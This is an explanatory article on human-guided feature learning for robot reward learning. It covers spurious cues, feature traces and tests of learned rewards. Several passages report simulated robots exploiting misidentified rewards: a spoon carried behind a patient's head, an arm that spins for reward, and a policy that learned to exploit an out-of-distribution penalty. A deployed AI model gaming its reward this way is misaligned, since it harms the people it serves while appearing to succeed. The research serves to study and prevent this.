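# Human-guided feature learning: using people's input to base learned rewards on the right features

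## Why a learned reward can rest on the wrong features

Human-guided feature learning is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which people help a machine work out which aspects of a task matter, separately from how much each one matters. It grew out of reward learning. A reward is a function that assigns a number to every situation or course of action, and a robot or software model then acts to make that number large. For many tasks, nobody can write this function down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a driver trades off on a highway (following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane) and admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently state how much weight each factor should get. Reward learning infers the function from what people do or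 choose. However, very different functions can fit the same behaviour, and some of them rely on the wrong features.

The running example is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The laptop's owner wants the arm to hold the cup upright and keep it away from the laptop.

### From measurements to a reward

The arm's software receives a raw state, the full list of measurements at one moment. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses 27 numbers for the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, plus the rotation of the hand. Closeness to the laptop must be computed from these measurements. It is a feature, a function of the raw state that represents one aspect of the task, as is the tilt of the cup. The paper defines closeness as max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between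 hand and laptop, so the feature peaks directly above the laptop and reaches zero 30 centimetres away.

The usual reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is a trajectory (the sequence of states the arm passes through), φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along τ, and θᵢ is that feature's weight. A negative weight on closeness to the laptop penalises trajectories that pass over it.

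People supply evidence about θ in several forms, and two of them matter most here. In a demonstration, a person guides the arm through the task. In a preference comparison, a person watches two trajectories and picks the better one. Neither kind of evidence is perfectly consistent, so the standard models treat both as noisy. For demonstrations the standard choice is the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model:

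P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

The number β measures how consistently the person acts on the reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on those with the highest reward. At β = 1 a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived this form by choosing the highest-entropy distribution over paths that still reproduces the demonstrated feature totals. Fitting raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the current reward would produce, lowers it when they contain less, and settles when the two amounts match.

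For comparisons the standard model is that of Bradley and Terry, from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(B) − R(A)]))

This is the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 with only two trajectories to choose from. As Li and Xu (2026) recount in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Luce later gave it an axiomatic basis, and McFadden showed that it also follows if a person compares two utilities that each include a random disturbance from a particular distribution. The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories, which is important for what follows.

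### Two features that move together

Suppose that in every training scene the laptop sits at the centre of a desk mat. Let x be a trajectory's average distance from the centre of the laptop and z its average distance from the centre of the mat, both in tens of centimetres. For trajectories of equal length, an average differs from a total only in scale. The owner's preference depends on x, so x is a causal feature. Nobody cares about the mat, but z predicts the owner's choices just as well, which makes it a spurious cue.

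Trajectory A keeps 10 centimetres from the laptop and trajectory B keeps 30. So x = z = 1 for A, and x = z = 3 for B. The difference in reward is 2θ₁ + 2θ₂, and the Bradley-Terry probability that the owner prefers B is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₁ + θ₂)))

The weights appear only as a sum, so a reward that depends only on the laptop, with weights (1, 0), and one that depends only on the mat, with weights (0, 1), both give 0.88. So does (3, −2), which rewards the arm for approaching the mat. Ten thousand more comparisons of this kind would determine θ₁ + θ₂ very precisely but would not determine either weight. Demonstrations do not help either, because the Boltzmann model compares each demonstrated trajectory with alternatives in the same scene, where x equals z for the alternatives too.

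Now someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table and leaves the mat where it was. Route C passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and 50 centimetres from the mat, and Route D does the reverse.

| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Probability of B over A in training | Reward of route C | Reward of route D | Choice in the new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1 | 5 | D, clear of the laptop |
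| (0, 1) | 0.88 | 5 | 1 | C, right past the laptop |
| (½, ½) | 0.88 | 3 | 3 | either |
| (3, −2) | 0.88 | −7 | 13 | D, clear of the laptop |

Li and Xu give the general condition for a utility that is linear in its weights. The comparisons can determine the weights if and only if a certain matrix, built from the feature differences of the compared pairs, is positive definite, meaning that the comparisons measure every direction in the space of weights. In its simplest form, the matrix is the sum of each difference vector multiplied by its own transpose. The pair A and B has the difference (2, 2) and contributes a matrix whose four entries are all 4. Its determinant is zero, and repeating the question only scales the entries, so the determinant stays zero. The unmeasured direction is (1, −1), which shifts weight from laptop to mat. Adding the pair C and D, with difference (4, −4), raises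 the determinant to 256. One question from a scene in which the laptop is off the mat therefore makes it possible to determine the weights, which no number of questions from the old scenes could do, though the learner still needs enough answers to estimate the weights well.

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so a learner can in principle use the slight mismatch between them to identify the right reward. In practice, this can take thousands of answers. If B beats A by 2 units on x and by 2.1 on z, the laptop reward predicts the owner's choice with probability 0.881 and the mat reward with 0.891. The learner would need roughly six thousand such answers before the data favoured the right reward by twenty to one.

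The usual check on a trained model, testing it on held-out choices, won't catch the problem either. Those choices come from the same scenes as the training data, so the mat reward predicts them as well as the laptop reward does. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the source of the letters x and z, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts held-out choices well but produces bad behaviour when a robot maximises it. Their simulated feeding robot, for example, moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Maximising the reward makes the problem worse because a search for the highest reward tends to lead into unfamiliar states, where the correlation between x and z is likely to break down.

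*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the mat example. The researchers placed a cup, which the arm had no need to avoid, beside the laptop and recorded the arm moving away from the pair. None of the four models trained on those recordings identified the laptop as the thing to avoid. All of them penalized the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. With these recordings, one model, which describes the hand's position relative to each object, learned something close to the intended feature. Two others marked too wide an area, and the fourth, an earlier method with less information about the scene, never linked the penalty to the laptop. The experiment shows that a model can need the right kind of data and still fail to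 learn the right feature from it, but it is little evidence of what untrained users would do, because the researchers produced all the recordings themselves.

### Hand-written features and learning from raw state

The older way to keep the mat out of the reward is to leave it off the list of features. An engineer writes a short list, and the learner fits only the weights. In their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used fifteen features: five for the car's lane or its position off the road, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the lane. Given two minutes of driving in each of five styles, the learner reproduced them all, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Ziebart and colleagues described each route through Pittsburgh by 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left turns. They collected 100,000 miles of taxi driving, discarded trips that were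 too short, too cyclic or too noisy, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest. On trips withheld from training, the predicted routes shared 79 per cent of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest routes. Short lists can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed, as Abbeel and Ng found in a grid world with 64 features when they told the learner which ones carried any reward.

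Neither method is guaranteed to find the true weights. Ziebart and colleagues call finding them an "ill-posed problem" because many weights, including all zeros, make the demonstrated trajectories optimal. Abbeel and Ng prove that if a robot's average feature totals are within ε of the expert's, its performance will be too, whatever the true weights are, as long as they are bounded in size. That is a strong guarantee and the right one for their purpose, but it holds only for the world in which the learner matched the totals. A robot with the mat reward can satisfy it perfectly at first, but the guarantee no longer applies once someone moves the laptop.

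The main drawback of a hand-written feature list is that it has to be complete. Abbeel and Ng bound the performance lost when it is incomplete, and their bound grows with the largest part of the true reward that the features fail to express. If the list omits the laptop and the owner's main fear is a spill, that part is large.

The newer approach drops the list and trains a neural network to map the raw state to a reward, so nobody has to foresee what will matter. But the network has to learn both the features and their weights from the same few trajectories, which a flexible function can explain in many ways. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that one demonstration of the cup going round the laptop fits equally well with a person who happened to keep the cup upright, or who likes curved paths. Even when they trained a network on a single feature, correlations within the raw state made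 it so hard to learn from positions and orientations together that they reported results for one kind of input at a time. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than 100 papers, that good end-to-end performance across a wide range of test conditions can take thousands of demonstrations for each task.

### Three faults that need different repairs

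A poor reward for the cup may have any of three faults, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

The list of features may lack one that the person cares about. For example, a robot arm carrying a cup may have features for the cup's tilt, the height above the table and the length of the path, but none for the laptop. When the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, the push also lengthens the path, so the robot learns that longer paths are better. Changing the weights can't fix this, because no weighting of these features captures what the owner wants. Someone has to add the missing feature, for instance through feature traces, which are recordings in which a person makes a single feature fall steadily from high to low.

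The reward can also use a spurious cue, as with the mat. The right feature may already be available, but the learner has nothing to distinguish it from the spurious one. A scene in which the two features don't coincide would fix this, as would the owner saying that the mat is irrelevant. The two faults can also occur together. If the list includes the mat and omits the laptop, the learner will give the mat the weight that belongs to the laptop. A comparison from a new scene will then show that the mat is the wrong feature, but it won't supply the missing one.

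In the remaining case the feature is on the list and has no rival, but nobody ever demonstrated it clearly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who concentrates on holding the cup level and avoiding collisions, and who passes the laptop now at one distance, now at another. Indifference to the laptop would leave the same record. They express this by giving each feature its own consistency βᵢ in the Boltzmann model:

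P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the data. When βᵢ is close to zero, weights of 5 and 0 predict the same demonstrations, so the data cannot show which weight is right.

They propose looking for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asking about them by name. They tested these questions with twelve people and a real robot arm. Participants who were told which feature was uncertain gave new demonstrations that improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale normalised by the range of possible rewards. The reward got slightly worse when the robot simply requested more demonstrations (by 0.018) and when participants first watched the robot perform (by 0.016). All three changes are small. The researchers also ensured that the robot always named the correct feature, so the study measures how much a good question helps but not how often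 a robot would find one. Still, more ordinary demonstrations did not help, as one would expect from the formula.

### What matters and how much it matters

In R = θ·φ, the features φ determine what the reward depends on, and the weights θ determine how much each feature counts. A robot learning from demonstrations has to learn both at once. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues argue that people should first teach the robot the features, and that it should learn the weights only afterwards. A robot that already had a feature for distance to a laptop could learn what the owner wants from very little further evidence.

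Bobu, Peng and colleagues turn the first half of that programme into a mathematical objective. They suppose that a person judges the task through a set of features φ_H, that the robot has its own set φ_R, and that reward learning goes wrong when the two fail to correspond. A good φ_R, in their account, captures everything relevant, leaves out what is irrelevant, costs the person little effort to teach, and is open to inspection. They score the match as

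ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over all the sequences of states that the robot and person might observe. F is the linear map that best recovers the person's features from the robot's. If the robot lacks a feature the person uses, even the best map fits poorly, and the first term adds a large penalty. The second term adds λ for every dimension of the robot's representation. The raw state scores badly on both terms. It usually holds the necessary information, but it has very many dimensions, and no linear map can turn joint positions into the concept of a laptop to avoid.

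In the desk mat example, a list with both x and z recovers the owner's feature perfectly but incurs a penalty of 2λ. Dropping either one reduces the penalty by λ. Over the training scenes alone, x and z are always equal, so a list with only the mat scores exactly as well as a list with only the laptop. The size penalty therefore favours dropping one of them but doesn't determine which. The formula favours keeping the laptop because its sum includes scenes in which the laptop is off the mat, and because it treats φ_H as known. No robot has access to φ_H, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues say they offer no practical way to solve the optimisation. The missing information has to come from people or from data in which x and z differ.

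The third fault, the poorly demonstrated feature, does not appear in ψ, because the robot can have exactly the owner's features and still not know the weight on one of them.

Splitting the problem helps only if the features people teach are good. Bobu, Peng and colleagues reproduce a comparison from the 2022 work on learning features. In it, a feature set taught one feature at a time had about a third of the alignment error of the raw state, but when the taught features were noisy, the error was about as large as the raw state's.

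## Testing which features a learned reward relies on

A person needs to know what a robot's current reward relies on before teaching it a new feature, and needs to know afterwards whether the teaching worked. Much the same tests serve both purposes. The first is accuracy on held-out comparisons, because it is easy to measure and because a reward that fails it has not learned even the pattern in its training data. Passing it shows very little, because a reward based on the wrong feature can also pass while that feature stays correlated with the right one, as with the desk mat. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that copy people's actions from camera images, describes a similar case, in which a robot locates a coffee cup by looking for the bowl that always stands next to it.

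### High accuracy and failed tasks

Tien and colleagues measured how badly a robot can behave even when its learned reward is accurate. In their three simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm must touch a target (Reacher), a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth (Feeding), and a robot must scratch a spot on a patient's arm (Itch Scratching). For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy (a rule that chooses the robot's action in every state) on the true reward. They then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which gave 324 trajectories of very uneven quality. They paired each trajectory with every other and used the true reward, rather than people, to answer all 52,326 comparisons without error. They fitted a neural network to these answers with the Bradley-Terry model, trained a new policy by trial and error for a million steps to maximise the network's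 output, and counted how often that policy succeeded.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The learned rewards were about as accurate on held-out comparisons as on training comparisons, so overfitting does not explain the failures. Task difficulty does not explain them either, since policies trained on the true reward mostly succeeded. More data helped substantially only in Feeding, where increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603. The same increase raised it only from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher and from zero to 0.013 in Itch Scratching.

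In Feeding, the network used a causal feature but learned the wrong function of it, which is why removing irrelevant inputs did not help. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in centimetres, along a line from the front of the head to the back, with negative values in front of the face. The true reward penalises distance from the mouth, so along this line it contains the term −|d|. Most of the training trajectories approach from the front, where −|d| equals d, and the network learned something close to d. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, however, −|d| is −20 while d is +20. A robot that maximises d therefore carries the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

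In Reacher, irrelevant inputs misled the learned reward. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort of moving, but the network also received the joints' angles and speeds. In the training data, faster arms happened to receive slightly higher rewards. The arm trained on the learned reward folded up and spun. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, and fell almost linearly as they added more back.

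Errors in the preferences made the resulting policies worse without lowering the measured accuracy. The researchers simulated people who choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better trajectory. In one set of runs, fewer than 3 per cent of the answers were wrong and test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the policies did far worse. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data that reached 0.985.

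Larger networks did not solve the problem. Results improved steadily with network size only on Feeding, which had the largest dataset. To see why, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions. On states from the training data, a large network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than a small network's (0.210 against 0.233), but on states visited during policy training it was further away (0.707 against 0.598).

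Hiding a causal feature was especially damaging. In a separate Feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the learned reward had access to every causal feature. Without information about the food, it succeeded only 4.0 per cent of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also lacked this information but was trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. This shows that the robot could feed the patient without tracking the food, even though it couldn't learn from comparisons that the food mattered. In Itch Scratching, the network failed despite having all the necessary measurements. Performance rose sharply only after the researchers added an input that marks whether the robot has just made a scratching motion.

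They also tried two remedies. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. For the other remedy, they collected new comparisons on the policy's own behaviour, adding ten trajectories in each of fifty rounds. Success remained low despite high accuracy, though the researchers describe this experiment as preliminary.

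### Is the reward at fault, or the training?

A robot may misbehave because its learned reward is wrong or because training failed to maximise a good reward. These cases can be distinguished by comparing the learned reward's score for the robot's optimised policy with its score for a policy that performs the task well. In the Feeding task, the optimised policy scored 277 under the learned reward and the good policy scored 124, but under the true reward they scored −27 and 129. Training had found a policy that scored higher than the good one under the learned reward, so the problem was the reward.

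Tien and colleagues got the opposite result in a side experiment with Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191 under that reward, while the good policy scored 816. Training had failed to produce the better behaviour, even though it would have scored higher, so collecting more human input would have been a waste of effort in this case.

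The comparison needs some example of good behaviour, though a few successful demonstrations would be enough. Passing the test also tells us only about the policies compared, since a stronger optimiser may later find a policy that scores higher than both but is worse for the person. When the reward fails, the two scores don't show which feature caused the failure.

### Finding a suspect feature

Gradient saliency is the usual way to test which inputs a learned reward relies on. It computes ∂R/∂sᵢ, the rate at which the reward R changes with each input sᵢ. For the weighted sum R = θ₁x + θ₂z, with x the distance from the laptop and z the distance from the desk mat, the gradients are θ₁ and θ₂, so a nonzero θ₂ shows that the reward relies on the mat. For a neural network the gradients differ from state to state, so Tien and colleagues plotted them over a whole trajectory. In the Feeding task,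 the gradient on the spoon's position should have changed sign behind the mouth, but it stayed positive throughout. Checking only whether the network used sensible inputs would not have revealed this error.

The size of a gradient can also mislead. In Reacher, the gradient on joint speed was small, but a spinning arm reaches such high speeds that joint speed still adds a lot of reward. So the researchers also plotted how widely each input varied while the robot followed its optimised policy.

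Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) introduced the method in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* and also found its main weakness. They trained a network on the true reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. Each input was a pair of images, one from before a move and one from after. The gradients indicated that the network mostly ignored the first image, although the true rule requires it to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, which happens in training when the agent is standing on the goal. They tested this with handmade images, and the output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal and close to 0 when they drew two goals with the agent on one of them.

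So the guess was right and the learned reward was wrong, but policies trained on that reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a world with two goals. The researchers point out that the learned reward would fail badly in a world containing an object that destroys goals. Saliency can therefore identify an input that the reward depends on, but it cannot predict whether the robot will behave badly as a result. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, similarly concluded that saliency maps for game-playing agents are a source of hypotheses that need separate experiments to confirm them. One alternative is to learn a reward that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, but according to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), this can reduce performance.

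### Disturbing the suspect

The simplest such experiment is to add noise to an input that should not matter and measure how much the reward changes. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) did this for a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. The raw state has 19 numbers, and each preference concerns only some of them. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the irrelevant numbers, repeated this five times, and averaged the variance of the resulting rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum, adding noise of this size to the mat feature z gives a variance of θ₂², which is 0 for the laptop reward (1, 0) and 1 for the mat reward (0, 1).

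The test requires someone to know already which inputs are irrelevant, and it cannot detect when a reward uses a relevant input wrongly, such as the spoon's position. The variance also depends on the reward's scale. Doubling every weight quadruples the variance without changing what the robot does, so rewards need a common scale before they can be compared. Noise can also produce impossible states. Nine of the 19 numbers describe the hand's rotation, and after independent noise is added to each, they no longer describe a rotation. The test is even weaker as a check after teaching if the teaching itself used noise. *Masked IRL* trains rewards to ignore random changes in irrelevant inputs, so a low variance shows that this training worked but not that the robot will make better choices.

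A test set that reverses the correlation contains only possible scenes. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds one with two cubes on a table. A simulated robot has to handle the larger cube. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube is always red and the smaller one blue, and the test set swaps the colours. The swap doesn't affect the accuracy of a reward based on size, but it makes a reward based on colour wrong wherever it used to be right.

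With camera images as input, the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward fell from 0.833 to 0.167 on the picking task and from 1.000 to 0.053 on a pulling task. The picking accuracies add up to one, as they would if the reward had used colour alone. Reversing a correlation gives a clearer signal than removing it, because a colour-based reward would score about 0.5 if the test assigned colours at random, the same as guessing.

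Results were less extreme when the network received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. Accuracy dropped from 0.980 to 0.540 on picking, but only from 1.000 to 0.987 on pushing. A learned reward therefore does not always rely on a perfect correlation in its data, so each reward needs its own test. When a single reward learned two tasks together, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised its picking accuracy on the swapped colours only from 0.573 to 0.693. The failure that Tien and colleagues described in 2022 still occurred in 2026, in new tasks and with image inputs.

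How well accuracy on unfamiliar data predicts what a robot will do is less certain. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.924 between this accuracy and the success of the resulting policies, but that figure comes from an experiment on transferring rewards to a new task, not from the tests with swapped colours. A reward can also give the wrong outputs in a changed scene and still lead to good behaviour, as in the grid world of Michaud and colleagues. In addition, the reversed test covers only the cue that someone thought to reverse. If the larger cube had also always stood on the left, swapping the colours would not have revealed whether the reward relied on position.

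### Measuring the cost with regret

Regret measures the harm to behaviour directly. Let R* be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and τ̂ the trajectory with the highest learned reward among a set of candidates. Then

regret = max R*(τ) − R*(τ̂)

where the maximum runs over the same candidates. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues computed it on a real arm, using recorded test trajectories as the candidates. Merker and colleagues use a close relative: they take the several test trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, average their true rewards, and divide by the range of true rewards in the test set. Both could do this because the researchers had specified the preferences themselves. In a home nobody has R*, and the nearest substitute is to show the owner the robot's chosen trajectory next to some alternatives.

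The example of the laptop and the mat shows how the tests can disagree. The true reward is x. A and B are again the trajectories from the training scene, and C and D are the routes past the moved laptop. C passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and 50 from the mat, and D does the reverse.

| Weights on laptop and mat | Ranks A and B correctly | Variance under noise on the mat feature | Ranks C and D correctly | Regret with C and D as candidates |
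|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 0 | yes | 0 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 1 | no | 4 |
| (3, −2) | yes | 4 | yes | 0 |

The reward (3, −2) wrongly favours being near the mat, but it passes the reversed test with no regret. Only the noise test reveals the error. Suppose there are two more candidates: route E, 40 centimetres from the laptop and 10 from the mat, and route F, 60 centimetres from both. The reward gives E a score of 12 − 2 = 10 and F a score of 18 − 12 = 6. D still scores highest of the four, at 13. If D is blocked, however, the robot takes E when F would have been better, and the regret is 2.

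The candidate trajectories therefore limit how informative regret can be. A fixed set of recorded trajectories is an easy test because the robot can't choose anything that nobody recorded. The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head appeared only when a policy was free to search for reward, so training a policy in simulation and watching it remains the harder test.

### Detecting a missing feature

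All these tests examine inputs that somebody has already listed. If a person's corrections make little sense in terms of the listed features, that is a sign that the list lacks one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) measures this by having the robot estimate β, the person's consistency in the Boltzmann model, from each correction instead of assuming a fixed value.

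Suppose the owner pushes the arm while it carries the cup. The robot works out how the push changed each feature it knows about, then searches for the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amounts. Its estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, as a list of forces on the joints, and u* is the gentlest equivalent push. The squared lengths measure effort, k is the number of joints, and λ is how much the person cares about saving effort. The formula follows from the Boltzmann model, under which the likelihood of β is approximately proportional to β^(k/2)·exp(−βλg), where g is the difference between the two efforts. Setting the derivative of its logarithm, k/(2β) − λg, to zero gives β = k/(2λg).

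Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, λ is 1, and the owner pushes the arm away from a laptop with a squared effort of 4.0. If the robot has a feature for the laptop, the gentlest push with the same effect on its features might take 3.8. The gap is 0.2, so β̂ = 7/0.4 = 17.5. If the robot's only feature is height above the table, the only effect it measures is that the arm dropped a little, which a push of 1.0 would have achieved. The gap is now 3.0, so β̂ = 7/6, or about 1.2. The second robot's feature doesn't explain most of the effort, which suggests that the owner cares about something the robot has no feature for.

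Neither value means much by itself, because both depend on λ and on the units of effort. The researchers calibrated theirs on pushes from twelve people, each told to correct a particular feature. The robot then used β̂ to estimate the probability that its known features explained a push, and changed its weights less when that probability was lower.

They tested this with another twelve people, who corrected either the height or the tilt of a cup. When the relevant feature was missing, a robot that estimated β̂ ended closer to the desired trajectory than one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. A low β̂ only reduces unintended learning, and the robot still has not learned what the person wanted. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues later had the robot ask a person to teach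 the missing feature when it detected that its feature set was incomplete.

β̂ can be low even when the robot has the right feature, because a push may be clumsy and waste effort, or because the feature is hard for people to demonstrate well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked people to keep a cup close to the table. The best trajectory by the robot's formula dropped to the table at once and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not identify the right explanation from a single demonstration, though it could from twelve together. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

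The opposite error may be more dangerous. In another experiment, the robot had no feature for distance to the person's body, and people showed it how to keep the cup away from themselves. Some of their trajectories also happened to stay clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered, so β̂ did not reveal the missing feature. The more features a robot has, the more often one of them will fit by accident. The method is also not meant for cases where the robot has the right feature but people demonstrate it poorly.

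### Missing, or present but in the wrong place

β̂ may also be low because the robot learned to avoid the laptop while the laptop stood in one place, and never connected the feature with the laptop itself. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robot should check for this before asking for a new feature. Otherwise it adds a feature every time an object moves, and having more features makes spurious correlations more likely.

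They check this with a second confidence, β̂_Δ. If the laptop has moved by Δ, the robot shifts its planned trajectory and the owner's corrected one back to where the laptop used to be and recalculates the features there. It then applies the same formula to each feature. A high β̂_Δ means that the feature belongs to the moved object and should move with it. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot assumes a feature is missing and asks the person for data.

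In their simulation, the robot had a laptop feature and a vase feature. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero along both trajectories, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the planned trajectory to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The gentlest push that explained the laptop feature's change equaled the actual push, so confidence was high. For the vase, the gentlest push was no push, so confidence was low. The robot moved the laptop feature to the new position. It can then use the same push in the original formula again, this time to update the feature's weight.

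The evidence is one worked example in simulation, with corrections applied by cursor. The method assumes that the person corrects one feature at a time and that the feature was right in its original place. If the robot learned the feature badly from too little data, shifting it will repeat the error at the laptop's new position. Someone also has to choose the threshold between high and low confidence.

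## Teaching a missing feature with feature traces

Once tests suggest that a robot has no feature for the laptop, someone has to supply one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed teaching it with feature traces. A feature trace is a recorded sequence of states along which one feature falls steadily from high to low. To record one, the owner places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The owner could instead rate individual arm positions with numbers, from "far from the laptop" to "right above it", but a network would need a great many of these ratings, and people are unreliable at giving them.

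A feature trace does not have to perform a task well. It usually starts in a state that a sensible demonstration would avoid, so it covers situations that demonstrations leave out. It also gives information about individual states, whereas a demonstration gives evidence only about the total reward of a whole trajectory.

### From traces to a feature

The feature φ is a small neural network that takes in the raw state and returns one number. Training compares pairs of states from the same trace. The Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature in place of the reward, gives P(s above s′), the probability that s has the higher value. The ordering loss covers every pair in which s comes before s′:

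L_ord = − Σ log P(s above s′)

A pair adds 0.69 to this loss if the network gives both states the same value, 0.31 if the earlier state is one unit higher, and 1.31 if it is one unit lower. A trace of 31 states, recorded in a single movement of the arm, provides 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs.

The ordering loss does not connect one trace with another. The network could satisfy it by running from 1 to 0 along one trace and from 9 to 6 along the next. A second loss therefore pulls the starts of all traces towards one shared value and the ends towards another:

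L_equiv = − Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

This sum runs over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends. A pair contributes the minimum, 1.39, when its two values are equal, and 2.25 when they differ by two units. The full loss is L = L_ord + λL_equiv.

Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equivalence pairs, 45 for the starts and 45 for the ends. This imbalance could produce features whose starting values differed from trace to trace. The researchers therefore used each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, which gave the 90 pairs a total weight of 4,500, almost the same as the ordered pairs. They also rescaled the finished feature by its lowest and highest outputs in training, so that the weights of different features were comparable.

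Some features have no steady path from their highest value to their lowest. For example, a feature may be highest above either of two objects and somewhat lower in the gap between them. A trace that begins in the gap starts below the feature's highest value. The person can indicate this by giving percentages for the start, v₀, and the end, vₙ, instead of the defaults of 100 and 0. Before comparing traces' starts, the algorithm adds (1 − v₀) times the feature's range to φ there. Before comparing their ends, it subtracts vₙ times the range from φ there. If the range is 1 and the person gives 50 per cent for the start, the algorithm adds 0.5, so a value of 0.5 there matches a value of 1 at the start of a trace with the default of 100 per cent.

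The comparisons determine the order of states but not the exact shape of the feature. For example, the closeness feature max(0.3 − d, 0) and its square order states the same way, but the square falls steeply near the laptop and slowly further out. Which one the network learns depends on the loss and the network itself, and the difference affects how the robot trades distance from the laptop against other things.

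The choice of traces also matters. If every trace moved the hand to the right, a feature for how far left the hand is would fit them all. A single trace to the left rules out that feature, and starting traces at several heights rules out height. But if the laptop always sits on the desk mat, more traces won't show whether the feature depends on the laptop or the mat, and neither would more comparisons. Someone has to move the laptop off the mat between traces.

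### From a feature to a reward

A trace shows the robot what closeness to the laptop is, but not whether the owner wants more or less of it, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls feature traces a "purely supplementary form of feedback". The robot has to learn the feature's weight in the reward from another source, and Bobu and colleagues describe two ways to do this in their 2022 extension of the method.

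In the offline version, the robot starts with no features. A person teaches them one at a time and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. The robot fits the weights with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, comparing each demonstration with a trajectory it plans between the same start and goal.

The online version begins with a robot that already has some features and is carrying the cup when the owner pushes its arm.

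1. The robot estimates β̂, its confidence that the features it has can explain the push. If β̂ is high enough, it skips to step 3.
2. Otherwise it pauses and asks for traces, trains the new feature, and adds it to the list with a weight of zero.
3. It goes back to the original push and works out the trajectory τ_H that the push implies, by spreading the displacement smoothly over the planned trajectory τ. It then updates the weights: θ ← θ + α[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ)], where α is the step size.
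4. It plans a new trajectory and carries on.

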